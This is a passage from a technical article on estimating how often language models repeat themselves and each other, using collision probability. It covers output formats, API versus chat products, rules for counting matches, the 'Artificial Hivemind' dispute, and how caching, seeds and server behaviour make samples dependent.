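The first two terms come from pairs of users on the same model and the last from pairs on different models. Pooling everyone's answers gives only the total, which can be the same for repetitive models that differ from each other and for varied models that are alike. If ten equally popular models each always give their own word, and no two share a word, the pooled θ is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if all ten models choose evenly among the same ten words.

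When a pool contains many models, most matches are between answers from different models. The census has 816 valid answers to "Pick a word", with at most eight from each model, so fewer than 1% of the pairs come from a single model. The pooled θ of about 0.22 is therefore almost entirely a measure of how often different models agree.

It also gives every model roughly equal weight, although real users are not spread evenly across models. If one model had 60% of users, both answers would come from that model in 36% of pairs. Popular models may also agree more than obscure ones. "Serendipity" made up 49% of the answers from the 87 models of major labs, but 28% of those from the other 18.

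Models tend to agree even when they avoid the most common answer. In the census, 91% of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in mistakes, with two different models' wrong answers to multiple-choice questions matching up to 3.2 times as often as they would if they were spread evenly over the wrong options. So θ_ab has to be estimated from data, since assuming an even spread would underestimate it.

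Parikh also tested whether particular pairs of models share rare answers more often than their general tendencies would predict. Parikh detected this in none of the 5,460 pairs, mostly because 96 prompts yield too few rare answers per pair. When Parikh grouped the models into families, models in the same family did share more rare answers than expected.

### Asking for JSON changes the answers

Software usually needs a model's answer in a fixed format such as JSON. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (Parikh, 2026) tested whether the format affects the answer. The study used 31 of the census prompts and 44 models, with four samples for each combination of model, prompt and format. It changed only the instruction "Reply with one word only", replacing it with a request for a particular format.

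On "Pick a word", the share of "serendipity" rose from 41% to 64% when the prompt asked for JSON, and the number of different words fell from 52 to 36. (The 41% comes from the earlier, 44-model version of the census. In the 105-model version it is 46%.) The pooled θ must also have risen. It is at least the square of the largest share, so it is at least 0.41 for JSON replies. For plain replies it is at least 0.17, and because no word exceeds 41%, it is at most 0.37, which would require two words at 41% each and a third at 18%.

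Parikh also measured surprisal, which is how unlikely a model's answers are among those of the other models, in bits. Lower surprisal means more conventional answers. These are the results for all the formats:

| Requested format | Share of "serendipity" | Pooled θ on "Pick a word" is at least | Change in average surprisal over all 31 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 41% | 0.17 | (baseline) |
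| JSON | 64% | 0.41 | −0.22 bits |
| XML | 59% | 0.35 | −0.23 bits |
| YAML | 65% | 0.42 | −0.09 bits (not significant) |
| CSV | 52% | 0.27 | −0.09 bits (not significant) |
| Square brackets | 41% | 0.17 | +0.13 bits |

Relying on one prompt is risky. YAML, for example, had the largest effect on "Pick a word" but no reliable effect over the whole set of prompts. Parikh suspects that JSON and XML make answers more conventional mainly because developers train models to use those formats when calling software tools. Forcing models to produce valid JSON, instead of just asking for it, lowered surprisal by only another 0.03 bits.

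On average, JSON makes each model only slightly more repetitive. Across all the prompts, models gave about 1.7 different answers in four tries in plain chat and about 1.6 in JSON. JSON mostly moved different models towards the same answers, so it increased matches between models far more than matches within them.

Some individual models changed their answers completely between chat and JSON. Parikh checked these cases with 20 samples in each format. Claude Fable 5 never named cerulean as a colour in chat but named it every time in JSON. It answered "carpenter" for an occupation 0% of the time in chat and 90% in JSON. GPT-5.6 Terra always answered "mango" for a fruit in chat and always answered "apple" in JSON.

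Terra's estimated θ for fruit is 1 in both formats, but the collision probability between the formats, calculated as if they were two models, is 0. The θ values alone don't show this difference, so a comparison of two settings should include the collision probability between them as well as θ for each.

### Measuring a product through its API

Researchers usually collect samples through an API, which lets programs send requests directly to a model. But most people use a chat product, which can add a system prompt, content filters, memory and web search. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chat products, notes that providers often update models without announcing it, so the model behind a given name may change during a study.

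Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat products. They repeated each question five times and measured how often two runs were both right or both wrong. This agreement averaged 96.9% through the API and 94.8% in the chat products. The gap was largest for GPT 5.4 Thinking, whose agreement was 96.5% through the API and 90.9% in chat.

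These figures are collision probabilities for a distribution with only two outcomes, right and wrong. Two identical answers are always both right or both wrong, but the figures also count two different wrong answers as a match, so the true rate of identical answers can be lower than these figures but not higher.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the products' behaviour through the API by adding the system prompts, which were publicly available for five models. This lowered agreement from 97.2% to 95.4%, which was not significantly different from the products' agreement. But the average difference in accuracy between the API and the products barely changed, from 6.5 to 6.4 percentage points, so an API setup can evidently match a product's consistency without matching its answers.

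Changing the sampling settings had no significant effect on accuracy, but providers may have ignored some of the requested settings. When Parikh reran the census at temperature 0, 47 of the 105 models showed no clear drop in variety, including every Claude model and every GPT model since GPT-5. A model that hardly varies at temperature 1 would show no clear drop even if the setting took effect. However, OpenRouter (2026), the service Parikh used for both studies, confirms in its documentation that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores temperature. A report should therefore describe the temperature as "requested" unless there is evidence that it took effect.

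Reasoning settings also affect a model's answers. Parikh tested 25 models with optional reasoning before answering, and 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. Answers also depend on how the model is run. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, run locally at reduced numerical precision, had the same most common answer as the API version in only 58 of 96 categories.

People who run open models themselves also choose the chat template, the markers that show which text comes from the user and which from the model. *The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) compared five small models with and without the full template on nine tasks. Outputs were less varied with the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. The paper measured variety by semantic distance and entropy, not θ.

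It is best to sample from the setup that the conclusion is about, such as JSON output for a claim about an automated system that requests JSON, or the chat product itself for a claim about that product. Wang and colleagues used a fresh chat for every question, turned off memory and, where possible, tools, and sent each question to both the API and the chat product within seconds of each other. These controls make the comparison cleaner but remove features that ordinary users have switched on. Even then, Wang and colleagues could not verify that the API and the product were running the same model, or rule out hidden variation between sessions.

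### Why four samples are enough for the pool but not for one model

Four samples from each of 44 models give 176 answers to a prompt, which form 15,400 pairs. Only 264 of these pairs (1.7%) contain two answers from the same model. Chance variation in any one model's four answers therefore has little effect on the pooled θ, and adding more models would usually improve the estimate more than drawing more samples from the same models.

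Four samples from one model on one prompt form six pairs, so the pair-count estimator can take only five values: 0, 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If a model gives one answer 70% of the time, its θ is between 0.49 and 0.58, but about a quarter of the time all four samples will be that answer and the estimate will be 1.

Four identical answers have at least a 5% chance of occurring if the most likely answer has a probability of about 0.47 or more, so θ could be as low as 0.22. For twenty identical answers to have the same chance, that probability would have to be at least 0.86, and θ at least 0.74. Averaging over prompts also helps, because six pairs on each of 31 prompts make 186 pairs for estimating a model's θ_avg.

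Parikh's follow-up used 20 samples to recheck answers that some models had given four times out of four in JSON and never in chat. Of these answers, 81% held up as real preferences specific to JSON, so four samples had been misleading for the other 19%.

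## Deciding when two outputs are the same

The collision probability θ depends on what counts as a match. Whether two B cells match has a right answer, at least in principle, because they either descend from the same ancestor or they don't. Two texts, however, can share wording, meaning, plot or structure, and people who care about different things will disagree about whether the texts are the same.

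Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, argue that whether homogeneous outputs are a problem depends on the task. The rule for matching outputs should also depend on the task. For a maths problem, usually only the final number matters. A teacher worried about students handing in the same essay would compare the arguments, and a publisher looking for copied text would compare the wording.

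Looser rules give higher values of θ. If a rule merges two outputs with probabilities p_a and p_b, it replaces p_a² + p_b² with (p_a + p_b)², which is larger by 2p_a p_b. For three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, θ is 0.38, but it rises to 0.5 if the second and third count as the same answer. A rule that treats all outputs as the same gives θ = 1 for any model. A claim that a model repeats itself 40% of the time therefore means little unless it states which outputs count as the same.

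Immunologists face a similar problem when they group antibody sequences into clones, because they can't observe a clone's ancestor and have to infer it from the sequences. In *Exploring the impact of clonal definition on B-cell diversity*, Pelissier, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared three methods of grouping. They scored each method on simulated data with known ancestry, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect). Requiring the most variable part of the antibody to be identical scored 0.67. Allowing about 10% difference there, but requiring the same gene segments, scored 0.90. The choice of method changed the diversity scores by more than one standard deviation, although θ changed less than the number of clones did, and the ranking of the samples stayed broadly similar. Pelissier and colleagues advise against comparing diversity scores from different methods, which is also good advice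 when measuring the diversity of language model outputs.

### From exact text to equal meaning

The strictest rule counts two outputs as the same only if every character is identical. It takes almost no computation and never matches two different texts. Any looser rule keeps these matches and adds others, so the exact-text θ is a lower bound on θ under any looser rule. Exact matches do happen between models. For example, Jiang and colleagues found that two Qwen models wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth. But the rule treats "Oak" and "oak." as different, and it finds almost no matches among long answers.

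Normalising the text before comparing outputs removes trivial differences. Software can convert everything to lower case and remove punctuation, extra spaces and articles, so that "Oak", "oak." and "An oak" all match. This takes little compute, but each step can merge answers with different meanings. Removing punctuation turns C++ and C# into C, and −5 into 5. Normalising also does not match "USA" with "the United States" unless someone supplies a list of synonyms. With one-word answers, a person can check the merged strings for mistakes.

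When only part of a long answer matters, it makes sense to extract and compare that part. Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, did this for questions such as who the best Twitch streamers are. They gave a model web pages to answer from, then repeatedly added articles the model had written from its earlier answers, or replaced pages with them. The model answered ten times in each round. GPT-5.2 extracted the names from each answer and grouped different names for the same streamer, and a text search then looked for mentions it had missed. Druck and Smith called the answers to such questions collapsed when all ten named exactly the same set.

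Extraction needs roughly one model call per answer, far fewer than judging every pair. However, it discards everything except the extracted items, so two answers can recommend the same streamer for opposite reasons and still match. When whole sets are compared, two lists that share nine names out of ten don't match. The extraction can also make mistakes, such as including "San Francisco" in a list of California restaurants.

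It works best when a program can test which parts of an output matter. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Entropy*, trained a model to repair simulations of an organism's metabolism by adding and deleting chemical reactions. Many sets of edits are equivalent because some of the edits are redundant. Gong and colleagues remove the redundant ones and treat two repairs as the same if the remaining edits are identical. (Program code offers a similar opportunity, since one can run two programs and compare what they do.)

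For most open-ended text, no simple rule can decide whether two outputs are the same, so researchers ask a model to judge whether they mean the same thing. Semantic entropy measures how uncertain a model is about the meaning of its answer. The method puts two answers in one cluster if each implies the other, then computes the Shannon entropy of the clusters. The same clusters can be used to estimate the collision probability θ, by taking the fraction of answer pairs that share a cluster. NoveltyBench uses a classifier trained to recognise answers that differ meaningfully.

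A language model judge can catch paraphrases that simpler rules miss. Its main drawback is the number of comparisons, because 800 answers form 319,600 pairs. To save money, Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 judge only 10 of the 45 pairs in each round. For questions that didn't ask for a list, they called the answers collapsed if all the judged pairs were paraphrases. If only 36 of the 45 pairs were paraphrases, ten pairs chosen at random would still all be paraphrases about 8% of the time.

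The judges also make mistakes. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the NoveltyBench classifier reached an AUC of 0.81 on human labels not used in its training. Given a random pair of outputs that people consider equivalent and a random pair they consider different, it scores the equivalent pair as more similar 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also warn against using language models to rate similarity, because the models give higher ratings to text that resembles their own and their ratings change with the wording of the request.

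Even a perfect judge would need to know how fine the categories should be. Someone has to decide, for example, whether "time is a tide" and "time is a river" are the same metaphor, and θ depends on that decision.

### Why "similar enough" causes trouble

If output A is identical to B, and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. This property, called transitivity, doesn't hold for "similar enough" because small differences can add up. A and C may be too far apart even though both are close to B.

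The fraction of pairs that match can depend on whether answers are clustered and in what order. Suppose the threshold for a match is 0.75, and answers A and B have a similarity of 0.8, as do B and C, but A and C have only 0.7. Without clustering, two of the three pairs match, a fraction of 0.67. A common way to build clusters is to compare each new answer with the first member of every existing cluster. If B comes first, A and C both join its cluster, so all three pairs match and the fraction is 1. If A comes first, B joins its cluster but C starts a new one, so only one pair matches and the fraction is 0.33.

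Clustering methods that group all the answers at once avoid the dependence on order, but whether two answers match can still depend on the rest of the sample. Pelissier and colleagues found that two B-cell sequences could fall into the same clone or into different ones depending on which other sequences were present. The pair-count estimator is unbiased only if a match depends on nothing but the two outputs. Otherwise, collecting more samples can change whether the first two match, and therefore change the quantity being estimated.

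One solution is to define the categories in advance from a separate set of outputs, then assign each new output to one of them. Another is to skip clustering and apply the rule to each pair. The share of matching pairs is then an unbiased estimate of the chance that two outputs match under the rule. However, that chance is no longer a sum of squared probabilities, so 1/θ can't be interpreted exactly as a number of equally likely outputs.

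### Averaging a similarity score

A similarity kernel avoids the threshold by giving each pair a score from 0 to 1. If k(i, j) is the score for outputs i and j, the expected similarity of two independent outputs is

θ_k = Σ_i Σ_j pᵢ pⱼ k(i, j)

When the score is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others, only the terms with i = j remain and θ_k equals θ.

The average score over all distinct pairs is an unbiased estimate of θ_k, for the same reason that the pair count is an unbiased estimate of θ. Each pair consists of two independent outputs, so its expected score is θ_k. This argument does not require transitivity, and it also applies to averages over pairs from different replicates.

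As with the plug-in estimate, comparing each output with itself makes the average similarity too high. Schaeffer and colleagues measured an average dissimilarity of 0.191 among 50 responses from one model, including the 50 self-comparisons, which have a dissimilarity of zero. Without them, the average dissimilarity is 0.191 × 50/49 = 0.195, and the average similarity is 0.805.

Kernels are useful when exact matches are rare. Gong and colleagues found that a small batch of repairs often contained no duplicates, which left their training method with no signal. They switched to the kernel exp(−(1 − J)/h), where J is the number of edits that two repairs share, divided by the number that appear in either. The setting h controls how quickly the score falls as J decreases. For two repairs with J = 0.5, the score is 0.37 if h is 0.5 and 0.007 if h is 0.1. As h approaches zero, the score approaches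 zero for all repairs that are not identical.

Using a kernel means choosing a scale instead of a threshold, and the resulting average is harder to interpret. An average of 0.8 could mean that every pair scores 0.8, or that a third of the pairs are identical and the rest score 0.7. If unrelated ideas typically score 0.7, the average can hardly fall below that, and 1/θ_k can hardly exceed 1.4, even for a model with unlimited ideas.

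### Correcting for false matches

Let s be the sensitivity of a matching rule, which is the share of truly matching pairs that it counts as matches. Let f be its false-match rate, the share of truly different pairs that it counts as matches. A share θ of all pairs truly match and 1 − θ do not, so

observed match rate = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Suppose the true match rate is θ = 0.01, the comparison detects a fraction s = 0.9 of real matches, and it wrongly matches a fraction f = 0.02 of different pairs. The observed rate is then 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0288, almost three times the true rate, and more than two thirds of the apparent matches are false. There are 99 different pairs for every matching one, so even a 2% false-match rate produces about twice as many false matches as there are real ones.

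If we know s and f, we can solve for θ. Writing m for the observed rate,

θ = (m − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here this gives 0.0088 ÷ 0.88 = 0.01, as it should. But s and f are themselves estimates. If we estimated f as 0.015, the corrected θ would be 0.016. With f at 0.025 it would be 0.004, and with f at 0.03 it would be negative. When θ is small, errors in the sensitivity s matter far less than errors in f. Changing s from 0.9 to 0.85 only moves the answer from 0.010 to 0.011.

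Estimating f to within about 0.001, a tenth of θ in this example, would require labeling nearly 20,000 different pairs. The correction is also unstable, for any value of θ, when s and f are close together. If a rule catches 60% of the true matches and 32% of the others, the correction divides by 0.28, which multiplies every error in m by 3.6.

Comparing two measurements is safer than interpreting one alone. Suppose the judge labels equivalent pairs as the same at rate s and different pairs as the same at rate f. If both rates stay constant, the observed difference between the measurements is s − f times the true one, so errors make it look smaller. In one of Druck and Smith's experiments, the share of paraphrase pairs rose from 22% to 89% as the model read its own articles. A judge with constant error rates would have understated this rise, so the judge could have exaggerated it only by becoming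 more lenient as the answers changed.

The formula works for kernels too, if s and f stand for the average scores of matching and different pairs.

The immunologists assume that there are no false clones, which, together with their other assumptions, amounts to setting s = 1 and f = 0. The true value of f does need to be very close to 0. The healthy person whose six libraries appeared earlier had a θ of about 0.0000004, so a false-match rate of one in a million would have made the estimate more than three times the true value. Long, randomly assembled sequences make a low enough rate possible, but few texts contain that much identifying detail, especially when the matching rule ignores wording.

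Pelissier and colleagues controlled false matches by adding sequences from unrelated people, who cannot share a clone with the person under study. They set the similarity threshold so that about 1% of these sequences matched their nearest neighbour in that person's data. This is much stricter than a false match rate of f = 0.01 per pair, because each added sequence has thousands of chances to match. With 30,000 sequences in the sample, the rate is roughly one false match in three million pairs.

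Antibody sequences from unrelated people are a fair test of a matching rule because people assemble their antibody genes by the same process. For text, using answers to different prompts as the pairs that should not match would make almost any rule look good. These answers differ in topic and vocabulary, so a rule can tell them apart without being able to distinguish two ideas about the same topic. This is one of the main points in the dispute about the "Artificial Hivemind".

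### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang and colleagues studied how much models' answers vary when a question has no single right answer. They collected about 26,000 such requests from real chatbot conversations and chose 100 to test. More than 70 models answered each one 50 times. They compared the answers using an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists, treated as vectors, is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated.

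Jiang and colleagues reported in detail on 25 models. In 79% of cases, a model's 50 answers to one prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models was almost as high, from 0.71 to 0.82, while random pairs from the whole collection scored 0.1 to 0.2. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight different models on average. Prompts that at least one of three annotators considered especially open-ended still had an average similarity of 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the rest.

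In their best-known example, they asked for a metaphor about time, plotted the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, and reported just two clusters, one for "time is a river" and a smaller one for "time is a weaver". They also tried min-p, a sampling method meant to increase variety, and reported that 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded from this that developers need to address the problem in training.

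Schaeffer and colleagues published their reanalysis in September 2026. They collected new answers from 15 models on 12 topics, and Jiang and colleagues privately gave them the original answers from 43 open models.

Their main objection is about the baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same prompt will resemble each other more than answers to unrelated prompts do. A fairer comparison is with pairs that answer the same prompt but express different ideas. They identified such pairs in two ways, by clustering the embeddings for 50 prompts and by having Claude Fable 5 label the core idea of each answer for 15 prompts. The results were similar:

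| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, different ideas (embedding clusters) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (Claude's labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, all pairs, as Jiang and colleagues reported for min-p | – | 81% | 61.2% |

The 0.8 threshold has a false-match rate f between 0.20 and 0.32, which is far too high for estimating a small θ. The embedding clusters are a somewhat circular test because they come from the same similarities they are meant to check. Claude's labels don't have that problem, and measured against them, cosine similarity had an AUC of only 0.73 for recognising a shared idea.

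A single similarity threshold also doesn't suit every prompt. The typical similarity between different ideas was 0.33 for one of the 15 labelled prompts and 0.81 for another. A model can therefore look more repetitive on one prompt just because answers to that prompt have to share more words.

But the original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. If the threshold caught every pair that shared an idea, the correction formula gives a θ of roughly 0.43 with f = 0.32, or 0.52 with f = 0.20. If it missed some, θ would be higher. This suggests that about half of the original pairs shared an idea.

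This estimate may be unreliable because the two papers used different sets of models and prompts. It may also compare averages with individual pairs. Jiang and colleagues describe the 61.2% as a share of pairs, but their corresponding chart for ordinary sampling shows the share of prompts whose average similarity falls in each range, and the min-p chart may work the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the two clusters. On the original answers about time, three standard clustering methods found between 4 and 44 clusters, although some deliberately coarse settings gave exactly two. Claude's labels gave a clearer result, with about 90% of the answers comparing time to a river and only 3.3% comparing it to weaving. The non-river answers were spread across many rare alternatives, with no sizeable second cluster. The answers to this prompt were therefore more concentrated than Jiang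 and colleagues had suggested, although time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics.

They also found the result about eight models hard to interpret. If the models were interchangeable, 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25 models. If no two models overlapped, the 50 most similar answers would all come from one model. Eight is between these, and nobody has measured the equivalent number for a group of varied writers.

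Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues rejected the conclusion about training. They had previously found no good evidence that min-p increases variety, so its failure is little evidence about other remedies. Changing the prompt, for example by asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, made the embeddings more varied. Among answers that Claude could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

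Jiang and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct reply, but their paper acknowledges that the contrast between river and weaver may oversimplify creative expression, and that embedding similarity may not capture all the variety in the answers. They also plan to test more sampling methods.

Both papers are consistent with models often repeating each other. Neither compares models with people, who might also often choose the river, since it is a very old metaphor.

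### One set of metaphors, many values of θ

The labels for time metaphors show how much the rule matters. Schaeffer and colleagues' own data contain 750 answers from 15 models. Most answers gave a single metaphor, but 132, from only five of the models, offered several. Claude recorded every metaphor in every answer, which produced 1,229 labels. Those 132 answers account for 612 of them, so fewer than a fifth of the answers supplied about half the labels.

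Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the effective number of metaphors from the Shannon entropy. It was 6.23 over all the labels, but only 1.86 for the 617 answers that committed to one metaphor. Their published counts also allow us to work out θ under several rules:

| Rule for a match | θ | Effective number (1/θ) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 0.0004 | about 2,400 |
| Two labels drawn at random from all 1,229 are the same | 0.27 | 3.6 |
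| Same complete set of metaphors | 0.49 to 0.52 | about 2 |
| Same first metaphor | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| At least one metaphor in common | at least 0.65 | at most 1.5 |
| Same metaphor, among the 617 answers with only one | 0.73 | 1.4 |

(These values pool all the models, so they mostly describe agreement between different models. The last column is lower than the entropy-based numbers because θ gives less weight to rare metaphors.)

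Each of these rules can be reasonable, depending on how users read the answers. Comparing only the first metaphor might be right if users tend to take the first suggestion. If they read all the suggestions, it makes more sense to count two answers as the same when they share any metaphor. This last rule isn't transitive, though. An answer that offers both a river and a thief matches an answer that offers only a river and an answer that offers only a thief, but those two don't match each other.

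A finer rule would lower θ again. Claude also recorded what each answer claimed about time, such as that no moment can be kept. The answers that used the river made 49 different claims, with an effective number of about 15, so two answers can easily share the river and say different things about time.

The order in which Claude read the answers may also have affected the labels. Claude worked through the answers in batches and could add new labels but not change old ones, so an early mistake would carry over into later batches. A later check merged five duplicate labels, which reduced 42 metaphors to 37.

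### Checking a rule against human labels

Before relying on a matching rule, researchers should compare it with human judgements on pairs from their own data. A practical procedure looks like this:

1. Write down what counts as the same, using the purpose of the study, before looking at any results. Include the awkward cases, such as menus, refusals and answers that fit no category. In Schaeffer and colleagues' data on ideas, Claude couldn't classify 20% of the ordinary answers. The most common idea had a share of 48% without these answers and 39% with them.

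2. Take pairs of answers to the same prompt, from the models and settings under study. Draw one random sample from the pairs that the rule counts as matches and another from the rest. When matches are rare, a single random sample would contain too few of them.

3. Have at least two people label each pair without seeing the rule's decision or the names of the models. If they often disagree, the definition needs work. A second language model is not a substitute. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a fresh model instance relabel 100 answers from each of their two collections, its main metaphor was among the original labels for 100 answers in one and 96 in the other. That shows the labels are consistent, but two models can make the same mistake.

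4. Estimate θ from both samples. Multiply the observed match rate by the share of those matches that people confirm, then add the remaining pairs multiplied by the share that people consider to be missed matches. In the earlier example the rule counts 2.88% of pairs as matches, of which 31% are real, and misses about one in a thousand of the rest. This gives 0.0288 × 0.31 + 0.9712 × 0.001 = 0.01. With 200 labelled matches and 1,000 labelled non-matches, the standard error from labelling is about 0.0014. Labelling 1,000 different pairs to estimate f, and then using the correction formula, would leave a standard error of about 0.005.

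5. If the rule has a threshold, choose it on one set of labelled pairs and measure the errors on another. Then check the errors separately for each type of prompt, since a threshold that works for slogans may fail for essays.

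## Collecting samples that are independent

Once the prompt, settings and matching rule are fixed, estimating θ requires only counting matching pairs of outputs. The count is reliable only if the two outputs in a pair are independent. Parameswaran and colleagues ensured independence for B cells by running PCR on separate portions of DNA.

For a language model, a replicate could be a conversation, an account, a day or a server region. The choice depends on how widely the samples share a source of dependence. If earlier messages influencing later answers is the only source, a new conversation is enough. If a chat product stores information about its users and uses it in new conversations, the replicate has to be a whole account. If the provider changes something overnight, the change affects all the accounts in use that day, so the replicate has to be a day.

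### How samples become dependent

In a conversation, the model receives all the earlier messages along with the new one, so its second answer depends on its first. This can make repeats less likely, since someone who asks for "another tree" will usually get a different tree. It can also make them more likely. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model to solve maths problems in a single attempt, then told it to try again after each wrong answer. In about 70% of the problems that it got wrong five times in a row, it gave the same wrong answer all five times. They attribute this to a concentrated output distribution, which means a high collision probability. But the model may also have copied its earlier answer from the conversation. Distinguishing these explanations would require a comparison with answers from five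 fresh conversations.

Asking for twenty trees in one reply takes less compute than asking for one tree twenty times, but a list rarely names the same tree twice. Comparing items from different lists doesn't fix this, because asking for a list also changes the distribution of answers. Suppose a model always answers "oak" when asked for one tree, and always names the same twenty trees, in random order, when asked for twenty. Two items from the same list never match, and two items from different lists match 5% of the time, even though θ for the original question is 1.

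Reusing a random seed can also create copies. The seed is the number that starts the sampling software's random number generator, and two requests with the same prompt, settings and seed tend to produce the same text. *DiFR* (Karvonen et al., 2025) uses this to check whether a provider is running the right model, by comparing the provider's output with that of a trusted copy that uses the same seed.

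Reused seeds are especially troublesome because they can make different replicates dependent. Suppose a script sends 20 requests in each of ten sessions and numbers the seeds from 1 to 20 every time. Of the 18,000 pairs between sessions, 900 share a seed. If the outputs in those 900 pairs all match, a true θ of 0.01 becomes an estimate of about 0.06, even with the between-replicate estimator.

### Cached prompts and stored answers

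"Caching" can refer to two things, and only one of them is a problem. Prompt caching saves the intermediate results a model computes while reading a prompt and reuses them when another request starts with the same text. This doesn't make the answers dependent, because the model still samples a new one each time.

OpenAI's current documentation describes its prompt cache this way, and adds that identical requests may produce different outputs. Anthropic's documentation also says that prompt caching doesn't affect output generation. Prompt caching should therefore leave θ unchanged. Short prompts like "Name a tree" aren't cached anyway, because the minimum length is 1,024 tokens for GPT-5.6 and later, and 512 tokens for the newest Claude models.

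Response caching saves a finished answer and returns it when the same request comes in again, so the repeated answer is the equivalent of a PCR copy. An application between the user and the model can cache responses, and research code often does so to avoid paying twice for the same request. A researcher who forgets to turn caching off will measure a θ of 1 for every prompt.

Neither company shares prompt caches between organisations. A researcher can therefore test whether prompt caching makes samples dependent by collecting them through two organisations and checking whether pairs from the same organisation match more often than pairs from different ones.

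### Busy servers and faulty servers

A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, where it always picks the highest-scoring token and should in theory repeat itself exactly. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The most common text appeared 78 times. These counts put the exact-text θ between 0.016 and 0.072, instead of the theoretical 1. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

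The cause is rounding. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the result. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order. When two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny difference decides which one wins, and all the later text depends on that choice. After the lab rewrote the software so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. (In some software, reading part of a prompt from a cache also changes the order of addition, so prompt caching is not always perfectly neutral.)

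At temperature 0, outputs vary with how busy the server is, so samples collected within the same minute may be more alike than samples collected hours apart. Server load matters much less at higher temperatures. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, consider its effect far smaller than that of ordinary random sampling.

The choice of server can affect samples at any temperature. OpenAI's system chooses a machine partly by the prompt's opening tokens, so identical prompts from one organisation tend to go to the same machine until traffic exceeds about 15 requests per minute. A test that repeats one prompt may therefore reach only a small part of the provider's hardware.

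This is harmless if every machine behaves the same way, but sometimes they don't. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, and in August and September 2025 three bugs made some of its answers worse. According to InfoQ (2025), one of them sent requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour. Anthropic explained that its routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server tended to have follow-up requests sent there too. During such a bug, two samples from one session would have more in common than two from different sessions. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's assurance that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load, but even if true, this doesn't rule out accidents.

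### What the copies do to the estimate

Suppose a researcher collects 20 samples in each of ten sessions. The true θ is 0.01, but 5% of the pairs within each session are forced copies. The 200 samples form 19,900 pairs, of which 1,900 are within a session and 18,000 are between sessions. A pair within a session matches if it is a copy, or if it is not a copy and matches by chance:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

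The pair-count estimator pools all the pairs, so on average it gives

(1,900 × 0.0595 + 18,000 × 0.01) ÷ 19,900 = 0.0147

Less than a tenth of the pairs have pushed the estimate up by almost half. The between-replicate estimator leaves them out and averages 0.01. (The copies still do some harm, because 200 samples with copies contain less information than 200 independent ones.)

The bias is larger with fewer, longer sessions. If the researcher had collected 100 samples in each of two sessions, with the same 5% of forced copies, nearly half the pairs would come from the same session and the pooled estimate would average 0.035.

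### One user or two

The two kinds of pairs can differ because of copies or because the probabilities vary from session to session. User memory, sticky routing or a change of model version may cause such variation.

Let p_s(i) be the probability of output i in session s, and let p̄(i) be the average of this probability over all sessions. Assume that there are no copies, so that samples within a session are independent draws from that session's distribution. Two samples from session s then match with probability Σ_i p_s(i)². This is the squared length of p_s, if one treats the list of probabilities as a vector. Pairs within sessions therefore estimate the average squared length:

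θ_within = average over sessions of Σ_i p_s(i)²

Two samples from different sessions s and t both land on output i with probability p_s(i) × p_t(i). If the sessions are independent, the average of this product is p̄(i) × p̄(i). Pairs between sessions therefore estimate the squared length of the average distribution:

θ_between = Σ_i p̄(i)²

For any output, the average of the square minus the square of the average is the variance, so

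θ_within − θ_between = Σ_i (variance of p_s(i) across sessions)

The gap between the two numbers is the amount of variation between sessions, just as the gap between θ_avg and θ_cross is the amount of variation between prompts.

For example, suppose the model answers "oak" with probability 0.9 and "maple" with probability 0.1 in half of all sessions, and the probabilities are reversed in the other half. Then θ_within is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Averaged over sessions, each answer has probability 0.5, so θ_between is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. Each answer's probability has a variance of 0.4² = 0.16 across sessions, and the two variances add up to the gap of 0.32.

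θ_between answers the question "do two users get the same output?", because two users are in different sessions. θ_within answers "does one user see repeats?" The two can be very different:

| How the service behaves | θ_within | θ_between |
|---|---|---|
| Draws every answer afresh from 100 equally likely ones | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gives each user one fixed answer, chosen at random from the 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
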